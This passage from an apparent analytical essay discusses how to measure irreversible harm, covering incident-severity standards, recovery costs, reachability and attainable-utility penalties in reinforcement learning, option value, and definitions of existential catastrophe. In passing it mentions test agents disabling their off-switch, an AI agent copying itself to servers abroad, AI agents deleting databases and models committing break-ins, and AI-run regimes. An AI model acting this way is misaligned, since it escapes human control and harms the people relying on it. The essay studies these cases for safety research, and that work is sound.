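The grades depend on whether the victim can recover without help and whether it knows how long recovery will take, both of which matter to people during an incident. The PocketOS deletion was Extended because the company needed its cloud provider and did not know when the data would return. Two days earlier, when the provider indicated that it could not recover the database, a reasonable employee might have chosen Not Recoverable. For a worldwide failure, however, Extended loses much of its meaning because there is no outside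 help.

NIST also advises teams to weigh the effort of recovery against the value it would create. If recovery is impossible, it recommends against a long and costly response unless the work helps to prevent a similar incident. In LEAK, for example, money spent chasing the copies would achieve little, but the same money might pay for vaccines or for screening orders of synthetic DNA. If those measures cut the risk of a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points a year, the world would be as safe as before the leak, even with the copies still in circulation. The assessor therefore has to decide whether the baseline is a world without the copies, which no amount of money can restore, or a world with the old level of risk, which may be achievable with enough spending.

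A separate industry standard rates flaws in software before anyone has exploited them. Its fourth version added an optional Recovery metric, which Rapid7 (2023), a security company, describes as a system's ability to resume performance and availability after an attack. Its values are Automatic, User, Irrecoverable and Not Defined. The metric is narrower than NIST's idea of recovery, because a server that restarts by itself after a break-in counts as Automatic even if the intruder has published everything on it.

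The metric also doesn't affect the 0-to-10 score that most people look at. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, supplemental metrics such as this one "do not modify the final score". Two flaws can therefore both score 8 even if one causes a brief interruption and the other destroys the system permanently.

The US government includes recovery in its score for national cyber incidents. The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from CISA, the country's cybersecurity agency, list recoverability among the attributes that analysts consider. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains that recoverability is one of eight categories, which analysts combine in a weighted average from 0 to 100. An incident from which recovery is impossible can therefore still get a low overall score if its marks in the other seven categories are low. An assessor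 worried about permanent harm should separately report whether recovery is possible.

### Decisions that are cheap to correct

The grades so far apply to failures. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge applied a similar idea to the decisions that come before them. He observed that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

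Because better forecasting would not solve the problem, Collingridge advised people to choose options that would be cheap to correct if they proved wrong. A decision is easy to correct when people can discover and remove a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little harm in the meantime. Estimates of recovery cost can easily leave out the cost of discovery. Anthropic's scan of about 481 million records, for example, repaired nothing but was part of the cost of learning how many break-ins its models had committed.

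A developer that withholds a model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run it, can publish them the day after deciding that this was too cautious. It loses only the benefits of publishing earlier. If it publishes the weights and regrets it, the result may be LEAK. Collingridge's approach favours waiting in this case, but it doesn't always. A hospital that postpones a useful diagnostic tool can reverse the decision at any time, but it can't go back and treat the patients it missed.

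The approach also works when nobody can say how likely a failure is, because the assessor only compares the recovery cost of each choice. But without probabilities, a tiny chance of a mistake that is hard to correct counts as much as a large one, and almost any ambitious project has some conceivable outcome that would be very hard to correct.

### What belongs in the bill

In OUTAGE, repairs cost $1 trillion and lost output totals 5% of one year's world output, or about $5.6 trillion using Stix and colleagues' annual figure of $111 trillion. Under their formula, the repairs alone would score 81, and the repairs and lost output together would score 87.

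Recovery cost includes only the repairs and any damage caused by the response, which is hard to separate in practice from the damage caused by the catastrophe itself. Suppose engineers had to take healthy parts of the payment network offline to remove the agents, and this caused a quarter of the lost output. The recovery cost would then be about $2.4 trillion instead of $1 trillion. Accountants would have to work out which shops closed because of the engineers' shutdown rather than the agents.

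Spending more can also be the better choice. If the world spent $2 trillion on repairs instead of $1 trillion and finished in six months instead of twelve, it would halve the lost output, saving $2.8 trillion. An assessor who looked only at recovery cost would rate the faster recovery as worse, and doing nothing as better than either. A figure for recovery cost therefore means little unless it is tied to a target, such as the lowest cost of restoring 90% of output within a year.

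### Losses that money cannot replace

PANDEMIC kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Stix and colleagues value each life at $50,000, which puts the cost of these deaths at $40 trillion and the score at 92. Valuing each life at $5 million would raise the cost to $4,000 trillion and the score to 106, even though the scale is supposed to end at 100, with extinction.

Neither figure is a recovery cost. Economists usually derive the value of a life from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. That value is useful for deciding how much to spend on safer roads, but paying it after a death doesn't bring the person back. Money also can't bring back an extinct species or a language whose last speakers have died. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats these losses as irreversible because nothing can replace what was lost.

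The most practical way to handle losses that people can't reverse, such as deaths, is to list them in their own units alongside the cost of restoring what people can restore. For PANDEMIC, the list would read "800 million deaths". Giving these losses an infinite recovery cost is accurate in a sense, but it makes the measure useless for comparisons, since a failure that killed one person would have the same recovery cost as one that killed 800 million. Leaving them out is worse, because PANDEMIC would then look like an economic slump.

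### Costs that survivors cannot pay

Repairs costing $1 trillion would take a little over three days of world output today. If the survivors of a collapse produced $10 trillion a year and needed $9.9 trillion of it to stay alive, they would have $100 billion a year to spare, and the same repairs would take ten years of their surplus. If they needed everything they produced, they could never start the repairs. The formula would give all three cases the same score because the dollar cost is the same.

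Recovery cost is more informative when divided by what the people responsible could spare each year. The result is in years, so it can be compared with recovery time. The measure also captures failures that are effectively irreversible because they leave people too poor to undo them. Prices would also change after a failure. Survivors without working factories might not be able to buy a large transformer at any price, so the assessor should estimate the cost of repair under the conditions the failure would create.

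In EXTINCTION, the amount anyone can spare for recovery is zero, because nobody is left. Stix and colleagues assign EXTINCTION a value of $543.5 trillion, which is partly an estimate of everything people own, so it measures what disappears. It can't serve as a recovery cost, because no amount of money could buy a recovery.

### Remedies that nobody will authorise

Officials may not use a remedy even when it is affordable. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that an AI system will do $100 trillion of damage, and that they could rule this out with a shutdown costing $5 trillion. The expected damage is $10 trillion, so the shutdown is worth its cost. But there is a 90% chance that the system would not have done the damage, and then the official who ordered the shutdown would have caused a $5 trillion loss with no visible benefit. Many officials would wait for better evidence, and by the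 time they had it, the shutdown might no longer work.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order drastic measures if they know that the public can withstand them. Secure food supplies, medicines and backup power would therefore both reduce the damage from a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one. The argument is plausible but untested, because no government has ever faced such a decision.

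Another option is to authorise the response in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings pass a safety limit. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce similar automatic cut-offs for AI with fairly little political difficulty. But automation suits small interruptions better than large ones, because a false alarm that stops share trading for 15 minutes is a nuisance, while one that cuts off a continent's electricity could kill people. Gruetzemacher therefore generally advises against automatic triggers for Class 2 responses.

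In REGIME, the obstacle to recovery is that only those who benefit from the police state can order the shutdown of the data centres that run it. Anyone else would have to overthrow them first. The shutdown itself might cost a few billion dollars, far less than the repairs in OUTAGE, so an assessor who reported only the technical cost would make REGIME look like one of the easiest failures to reverse. The assessor should also report the probability that someone with the necessary power would go ahead.

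Even a cheap recovery that everyone supports can turn out badly. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by its speed, whether legitimate government continues, and whether people can still change course afterwards, and would count it as inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power. If OUTAGE ended with the same $1 trillion of repairs, but one official had used the emergency to take permanent control of the electricity grid, the recovery cost would be the same.

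## The share of earlier options still reachable

Measures of reachability compare people's options before and after a failure. They detect losses that don't change recovery time or recovery cost. For example, when the official in OUTAGE takes permanent control of the electricity grid, people can no longer bring about a future in which someone else runs it.

The exact definitions come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. An agent that gets reward only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on closing off options. The formulas for this penalty can also measure the options lost in a failure that has already happened.

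### Reachability and relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and E is the average over chance events. The maximum is over every course of action open to the agent. If the agent never reaches y, γᴺ counts as zero. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, a future that people are sure to reach in 50 years has a reachability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. If they had an even chance of reaching it then, and no chance later, its reachability would be about 0.30. When γ = 1, delay makes no difference, and reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching y that the agent can achieve.

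The simplest penalty, unreachability, is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. Without discounting, it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything it can't undo, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking the first egg incurs the full penalty, so setting the kitchen on fire doesn't increase it.

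Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach, instead of only the baseline:

loss = average over all states s of max[R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0]

The baseline is b and the current state is c. A state that has become easier to reach counts as zero, so gains can't cancel losses.

Suppose that before a failure people could have brought about any of eight futures immediately, so that each had a reachability of 1. Afterwards, six can still be reached immediately, one would take 50 years to reach, and one can never be reached. Without discounting, only the unreachable future counts as a loss, and the total loss is 1/8, or 0.125. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, the delayed future also loses 0.395 of its reachability, so the total loss is 1.395/8, or about 0.174. The lower the discount factor, the closer a long delay comes to counting as a permanent loss.

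### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues tested these penalties in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the Box world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways, so the agent can push it back later. Agents with the unreachability penalty cornered the box whichever baseline they had. Even the sideways push made the exact starting position unreachable, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it, so both routes received the same penalty. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route, because cornering the box makes every state in which the box is somewhere else unreachable.

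The other two worlds tested the choice of baseline. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as fast whether or not it touches the dish. In Vase, a belt carries a vase towards its destruction, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The table shows what agents with discounted relative reachability did.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
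|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took the dish away from the person | Saved the vase |
| Inaction: the world if the agent had never acted | Left the dish alone | Saved the vase, collected the reward, then put it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction: the world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Left the dish alone | Saved the vase |

Taking the dish to stop the person from eating the sushi is called interference. Once the sushi is eaten, no state that includes it is reachable, so if the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for a loss it didn't cause. Putting the vase back on the belt is called offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so if that outcome is the baseline, the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Without discounting, relative reachability avoided offsetting, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible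 and so carries no penalty.

Stepwise inaction did best in these experiments, but it fails to penalize some of the harm an agent causes. An agent driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so compared with that outcome, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. They therefore recommend comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, the baseline that led to offsetting two years earlier.

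Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both cancel an effect the agent has had on the world. What people want makes the first considerate and the second absurd, and no choice of baseline can supply that information.

Grading a past failure doesn't involve training an agent, so these incentives don't arise directly, but the baseline still affects the grade. If the baseline were the world just before the failure, the grader would blame the failure for the loss of options that were closing anyway, such as the chance to record a language whose last speakers were already dying.

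### Attainable utility

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures options by goals instead of states. The attainable utility of a goal is how much reward an agent could collect from now on if it pursued that goal as well as possible. The method penalizes each action in proportion to the total change it would cause in the agent's attainable utility for a set of goals, compared with doing nothing. Relative reachability is roughly the special case that has one goal for each state and counts only decreases.

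The goals can be arbitrary. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and as few as five were enough to keep an agent from pushing the box into a corner. They attribute this to many goals depending on the same things. Breaking a factory's machines, for example, makes it harder to produce almost any kind of widget, so an agent that protects a few arbitrary goals will tend to protect the one its designers intended.

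Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses in attainable utility to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent can achieve nothing once people switch it off, so disabling the switch increases its attainable utility for nearly every goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. In their tests, an agent with the relative reachability penalty disabled the switch and also put the rescued vase back on the belt. The full version of attainable utility passed all five tests. They expected relative reachability to pass too if it had the same baseline and counted gains. A simpler version of attainable utility, which looked only one step ahead, failed the off-switch test because the benefit of staying on came later.

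Whether a measure counts increases in an agent's options, as well as decreases, matters for loss of control. Suppose an AI agent copied itself to servers in several countries and then did nothing. A measure that counted only decreases would score this as zero, but attainable utility would score it high, because the agent could now pursue almost any goal more effectively. The drawback is that a cure for malaria would also count as a large impact. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for every change will do less good.

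Attainable utility has also worked outside toy worlds. *SafeLife*, a set of puzzles built on Conway's Game of Life, has levels with billions of possible states, while the gridworlds have dozens. When *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the puzzles, neither relative reachability nor attainable utility was ready for worlds that large and changeable. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility to *SafeLife* using a single goal, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. On the most chaotic of four tasks, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% as many side effects. On another task, it removed only a quarter of the side effects, and a crude penalty on any change to the board did much better. When Turner and his colleagues raised the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

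### Learning what cannot be undone

Both measures need a way to work out what is reachable. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) tried to do this by training a model to put pairs of events in chronological order. If two events always come in the same order, as when a vase is intact and then broken, the change between them is probably irreversible.

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, used a similar idea to give each state a number that tends to rise over time. Breaking a hundred vases raised this number about a hundred times as much as breaking one. The result depends on whose behaviour the model learns from. They mention kintsugi, the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery. A model trained only on behaviour in a kintsugi workshop would learn that vases go from broken to whole. To avoid this, they used an agent that acted at random, but such an agent never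 tries anything difficult, including difficult repairs.

An order-based method also can't recognise a permanent trap once everything has stopped moving. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, consider an object that has fallen to the floor where a robot can't reach it. Each moment looks just like the next, as it would if the object were resting safely on the table. Their alternative saves the current state in a simulator, tries a range of ways to get back to the start, and then restores the saved state. They describe the resulting labels as a lower bound on irreversibility, but the labels seem to be an upper bound, because a search that misses a way back will label a recoverable state as irreversible. The owners of the three deleted databases made a similar mistake before someone found the copies.

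*REVERSAL-BENCH* shows that an accident's surroundings can determine whether the loss is permanent. A robot arm that nobody reset between attempts pushed objects off the table more often as the targets moved closer to the edge, until about 95% of its runs ended with an object permanently lost. With a shelf fixed just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects went over as often as before but none were permanently lost. In a harder test, a learned monitor predicted very accurately which objects would fall, but they fell at the same rate. Even perfect information didn't reduce the falls, because the arm couldn't get in front of a sliding object. An accurate warning of an AI failure may likewise come when no available action would help.

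Another approach is to count successful returns. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates how reversible an action is from how often the agent gets back within a set number of steps, and penalises only actions whose estimate falls below a threshold. In Shaik and Venkataraman's tests, an agent with this kind of rollback mechanism still ended up in traps more often as the traps grew, and it couldn't learn a way out because none existed.

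### Options and AI agents in 2026

Much recent work has moved from gridworlds to AI agents that use software tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own context, which it can always roll back by deleting the latest entries, from its effects on the outside world, which it can only partly roll back. The paper classifies an action as irreversible if nothing compensates for it or if the compensation costs too much, so its definition combines reachability with recovery cost. *POLAR* (2026) scores actions from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse can score close to 1, one that can only be compensated for scores lower in proportion to what is lost, and one with an external side effect scores 0.

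Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 software tools into five classes and put 21.5% of them in the least reversible one. For exact restoration, they require that someone has a full record of the earlier state, that the person restoring it has the authority to do so, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The ratings are uncertain. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI and agreed with only 75.

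The experiments also show that returning to an earlier state doesn't necessarily restore one's options. Restoring a file from a snapshot reproduced the original perfectly but erased anything a colleague had added since the agent's edit. A society that returned to the day before a failure would likewise lose whatever people had built since.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a successor to attainable utility. The method accepts almost any scoring function in place of attainable utility and adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, with a formal guarantee on how often the agent breaks the limit. Designers no longer have to guess the right strength in advance, but they still have to choose what to score.

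*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) identifies an error in how many AI planners estimate their distance from a goal. They use a symmetric distance, which is the same in both directions, so if getting into a trap takes one step, the distance implies that getting out takes one step too. The paper proves that such a planner adds only a limited penalty for a permanent trap, however long the task is, and may therefore choose a risky short cut over a safe detour. Anyone who estimates how easy recovery would be from how easily a failure happened makes the same mistake.

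### The counting problem

The measured loss depends on how finely an assessor divides the futures, even when the failure is the same. In the example of the eight futures, one was gone, and the undiscounted loss was 0.125. If the lost future was "people settle Mars", an assessor might split it into settlements run by governments, companies and religious communities. There would then be ten futures, three of them gone, and the loss would be 0.30. If the assessor instead split six of the seven surviving futures into ten each, there would be 62 futures, one of them gone, and the loss would be about 0.016.

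Counting reachable states gives odd results even in a gridworld, where the program fixes the list of states. Suppose a room holds a hundred vases, each intact or broken, and an agent can break vases but not mend them. At first every combination is reachable. Breaking one vase rules out every combination in which it is intact, which is half of them, so the undiscounted loss is 0.5. Breaking a second raises the loss to 0.75, and breaking all hundred raises it almost to 1, with the last fifty adding less than a trillionth. Under relative reachability, breaking all hundred vases is therefore only almost twice as bad as breaking one.

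Economists who study freedom of choice ran into the same difficulty. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) started from three plausible conditions: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, and adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more. They proved that the only way to rank menus that meets all three conditions is by the number of options. By that rule, a choice between a red car and an otherwise identical blue one offers as much freedom as a choice between a car and a train. Most people would reject that, and the condition to give up is probably the third, because a blue car adds a lot to a menu that has only a train but hardly anything to one that already has a red car.

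David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave a different reason to want options, which is that people don't yet know what they will prefer. In his model, the value of a menu is a weighted sum of the value of its best option in each possible future state of mind. Near-duplicates add almost nothing to the menu's value, because a person takes only one of them.

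Suppose each of the eight futures is equally likely to turn out to be the one people want most, and that getting their favourite is worth 1. If one future disappears and the next best is worth 0.9, the expected loss is 1/8 × 0.1, or 0.0125. If the next best is worth only 0.2, the expected loss is 0.1. The loss therefore depends on how good the substitutes are. Splitting the lost future into three versions changes neither figure, as long as the versions' chances add up to one in eight.

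Another reply is to weight options by value. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which an agent could learn from human feedback. If the lost future carries 40% of the total weight, the loss is 0.40. Splitting that future into three and dividing its weight among the parts leaves the loss at 0.40. Weights can also discount options that nobody should want. An unweighted count treats a treaty that made nuclear war impossible as a loss, because it closes off many states of the world.

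The weighted version is better for grading failures, but it requires an assessor to decide which options are valuable. Much of the original appeal of reachability was that it could be measured without that decision. Philosophers who describe humanity's potential as a set of possible futures have to make the same decision. Using random goals, as Turner and colleagues do, avoids it only to the extent that different goals depend on the same things.

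### Putting a price on an open option

Economists worked out in the 1970s how to value an option that a decision would close. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry that year studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop wild land. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the model with two periods. Development in the first period is permanent, while preservation leaves the choice open until the second, when people know more about the benefits.

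Publishing the weights of an AI model has the same structure. Suppose publication would bring $10 million in benefits this year. From next year, there is an 80% chance that it brings another $40 million and a 20% chance that misuse leads to a $60 million loss. Tests will show which outcome to expect by the start of next year.

- Publishing now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = $30 million.
- Publishing next year whatever the tests show is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = $20 million.
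- Waiting, and publishing only if the tests go well, is worth 0.8 × 40 = $32 million.

A developer who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at $20 million and publish now for $30 million. Taking that chance into account raises the value of waiting to $32 million, so the developer would wait. The $12 million difference between the two values of waiting is the quasi-option value. Fisher shows that it is never negative and doesn't depend on disliking risk, and admits to having been among the generations of analysts who left it out. A theft would cost the public the same amount if thieves published the weights at the end of this year, just before the test results arrived, because the expected value would be $20 million instead of $32 million.

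The OECD stresses that even under uncertainty and irreversibility, delay has this value only if people can learn something by waiting. If the tests had only an even chance of giving an answer, waiting would be worth $26 million, the quasi-option value would fall to $6 million, and publishing now would be the better choice. Precautions can be irreversible too, since nobody can recover money spent on equipment that has only one use.

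Business economists use a related figure, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, for the value of being able to postpone an investment. In this example it differs from quasi-option value, although Fisher argues that the two are the same. A developer who can wait and learn expects $32 million. Without that ability, the developer would publish now and expect $30 million, so on Fisher's definition the ability to postpone is worth only $2 million. The two figures are equal only if waiting would be the right choice even without learning. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, also treats them as separate concepts. An assessor who reports the value of a lost option should therefore say what people would have done without it.

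Pricing avoids the counting problem because the price stays the same when an outcome is split into finer ones with the same total probability and benefits. But pricing requires far more information. The developer in the example knew the size and probability of both possible outcomes, and nobody has such figures for a world under REGIME.

### Lost options and irreplaceable losses

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. To make the word useful, Sunstein distinguishes two narrower meanings. A harm may be irreversible because it closes off options that people might later want, the loss that Arrow and Fisher priced. Or it may be irreversible because nothing can replace what was lost, the sense already used for deaths and extinct species.

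The share of earlier options still reachable can differ from how much has been irreplaceably lost. If an AI agent deleted the only recording of a great singer, concert halls could still put on music every night, and almost the only futures ruled out would be those in which someone hears that recording. A count of options would show almost no loss, but for people who loved the singer the loss would be total. By contrast, a company that signs a ten-year contract with one cloud provider gives up many options but loses nothing unique.

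In PANDEMIC, a world with the same population and output as before may be reachable again after a couple of centuries. If an assessor describes futures by population and output, the failure then reduces reachability only slightly, because the description doesn't distinguish the people who died from those born later. Adding "the same people are alive" to the description would make the loss permanent, but it would also count a permanent loss in any year when somebody dies of old age. Reachability is a poor measure of irreplaceable losses, so they need to be listed separately here too.

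### LEAK

Reachability falls on the first day in LEAK, before there is any damage to repair, but how far it falls depends on which futures the assessor includes.

If the baseline is the exact state before the leak, when no strangers had copies, nobody can return to it, and unreachability is 1. The leak does not meet Waghmare and Sufi's condition that no outsider has received anything. They put deliberate disclosure in their least reversible class even if the sender can delete the message.

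Relative reachability produces a more moderate result. The small yearly risk adds up, so if a future can be reached only when no event like PANDEMIC happens first, it loses about 10% of its reachability if it is 100 years ahead and about 63% if it is 1,000 years ahead. But with a yearly discount factor of 0.99, a future 1,000 years ahead had a reachability of only about 0.00004 even before the leak, so losing most of that barely affects the average.

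The measured loss also depends on how the assessor words a future. "A world that never had an engineered pandemic" becomes less likely every year and is permanently out of reach once such a pandemic happens. "A prosperous world in 2200" could survive a pandemic. "A world as safe as before the leak" might be only a few years away if governments spent enough on defences. Each fairly describes something people might want, but the loss ranges from slight to severe.

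LEAK also gives everyone who has a copy new options, including mass murder. Relative reachability doesn't count gained options, and it applies to a single agent. If that agent is humanity as a whole, it could already make the pathogen, so its options haven't changed. The danger shows up only if the assessor treats the people who have copies separately from everyone else.

### From gridworlds to societies

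The most obvious obstacle, and probably the easiest to get around, is the number of states. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every state with every other one. A society described by 50 yes-or-no facts would have about 10¹⁵ possible states and 10³⁰ pairs of them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative set of states instead, and the SafeLife results show that one well-chosen goal can sometimes replace a great many.

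The result with a single goal may not carry over to people. In SafeLife, destroying a pattern is bad for most goals, so an assessor could detect the damage using nearly any goal. In a society, goals conflict. A police state makes it easier to keep order and harder to publish a newspaper, so an assessor who sampled only the goal of keeping order would find that REGIME had increased people's options.

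A gridworld also has only one agent, and the formula assumes that this agent makes the best possible choices. For PocketOS, that would have meant calling the right person at Railway immediately, which the founder didn't know to do. For humanity, it might mean everyone refusing to obey the police state on the same morning, which would bring REGIME down in a day. By this measure, hardly anything short of extinction closes many futures. The result also depends on who the agent is, because no futures have closed for the ruler of REGIME.

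It seems more useful to estimate what people would actually manage, given what they are likely to know and how well they can coordinate. The yearly chances in REGIME already reflect this. With them, a free society has a reachability of 0.8 without discounting and about 0.44 with a yearly discount factor of 0.99. Real assessors would have to guess the yearly chances, and those guesses would affect the result far more than the choice of formula.

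Nobody can check the guesses by experiment, either. Shaik and Venkataraman could save a simulated world, try to recover from an accident and then restore the saved state, but they note that this can't be done even with a real robot. Past cases give some idea of how often societies have recovered from coups or epidemics, but there are no past cases of recovery from a world government run by AI.

These problems all get smaller if the assessor doesn't try to list every state. A short list of futures that people clearly care about would be enough. For each future, the assessor would state its weight, who would have to bring it about, and separate estimates of its probability and the time needed.

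## Permanent loss of future value

An assessor can calculate the expected value of the future by multiplying each possible future's weight by its probability and adding the results. The fourth measure is the share of this value that a failure permanently removes. Philosophers developed the definition of this share while trying to define existential catastrophe. The earlier definitions each gave a poor result in at least one case.

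### Extinction

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe includes only human extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found that even this definition needs several changes. It has to specify premature extinction, because humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. It also has to exclude cases where people evolve into another species, or move to other planets and leave Earth empty, since these are not necessarily terrible. Greaves therefore settled on the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. Under this definition, the replacement of every human by conscious AI systems would probably not be an existential catastrophe.

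The repaired definition still misses failures that leave people alive. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the takeover had already done most of the damage.

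### Destruction of potential

Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, defined it to include such cases as well as extinction. In his later wording, an existential risk threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic ..." of its potential for desirable development. Under this definition, the surveillance state counts as a catastrophe from the day it takes over.

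Some futures could permanently lose value without looking catastrophic to anyone living in them. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, in which the world irrevocably gives up further technological progress. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the decision may ruin its prospects for life.

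Bostrom's definition fails in the second totalitarian example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Calling the takeover an existential catastrophe stops sounding right if people escape, because the destruction was then not permanent. Refusing to call it one also seems wrong, because people had the same reasons to prevent it as in the first example. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential "isn't binary", since a regime can remove most of it but not all.

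In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and stipulates that this includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery". He deliberately leaves vague how remote the chance must be. Convergence Analysis would define it as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. Both definitions cover cases with a slight chance of recovery, but neither helps an assessor much when the chance is 20% or 40%.

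### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where value means whatever people care about. Suppose the future of a free world is worth 100, a regime's rule is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 5%. The takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 5. If the regime later discovers the only way out and closes it, expected value falls from 5 to 0. Each event removes most of the remaining expected value, so both are existential catastrophes under this definition.

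If people escape instead, expected value rises from 5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a rise an existential eucatastrophe. They think at least one has probably happened already, with the origin of life.

Defining the loss in terms of expected value makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Under Bostrom's wording, a loss is either permanent or not, so a later escape shows that it was wrong to call the loss permanent. Under the expected-value definition, a regime that people have a 40% chance of escaping does less damage than one they have a 5% chance of escaping, and an assessor can rank the two without deciding whether either is permanent. A later escape also doesn't change the takeover's rating, which depends on the chance of escape at the time of the takeover.

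### A formula and a threshold

Greaves turned "a large fraction" into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

E(now) is the expected value of the future on present evidence, and E(C) is what it would be if C happened. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, so the bracketed term is the value of humanity's future. α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too.

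For example, suppose expected value is 100 now and would be 10 if humanity painlessly died out, because other animals would live on. Humanity's future is then worth 90. A failure that lowered expected value to 40 would remove 60 of the 90, or 67%, which passes the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. Since the formula uses only differences, adding 1,000 to all three expected values would still give 67%. The loss can also exceed 100%. A failure that caused mass suffering and lowered expected value to −80 would remove 180, or 200% of the value of humanity's future.

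The formula makes sense only if premature extinction would be very bad, so anyone who denies this would need a different benchmark. Greaves notes that some people do deny it. They may care far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, or think that humanity does more harm to animals than good to itself.

A loss can also be enormous without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century who live in torment, after which life returns to normal by 2200. The total loss might match that of extinction, but the future after 2200 is as good as it would otherwise have been. Greaves's preferred definition therefore requires a permanent loss of expected value. An assessor has to treat permanence as a forecast made at the time of the event. Otherwise, an escape would again show that the loss had not been permanent, which is the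 same puzzle that arose with the second totalitarian regime.

Any measure that counts only losses above a threshold leaves out the smaller ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes governments that could eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, which would permanently reduce the value of civilization by 5%. Not forming it is better, because that would preserve 99% of expected value instead of 95%. But a 5% loss isn't an existential catastrophe by either of Greaves's thresholds, so officials who counted only existential catastrophes would form the world government.

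How often this matters depends on how the possible futures are distributed. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. In a reply to *Against Maxipok*, a forum version of the same argument, one reader guessed that most permanent arrangements that rule out the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value. If so, most of them would exceed even a 90% loss threshold. An assessor who reports the percentage lost, with or without a threshold, doesn't have to take a side on how futures are distributed.

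### Hindsight or expectation

An assessor could measure the value a failure actually destroyed instead of the expected loss. Greaves considers this a reasonable definition, but it has awkward results. For example, nobody could be certain whether a dictatorship's takeover had been an existential catastrophe while the dictatorship lasted, because it might still fall.

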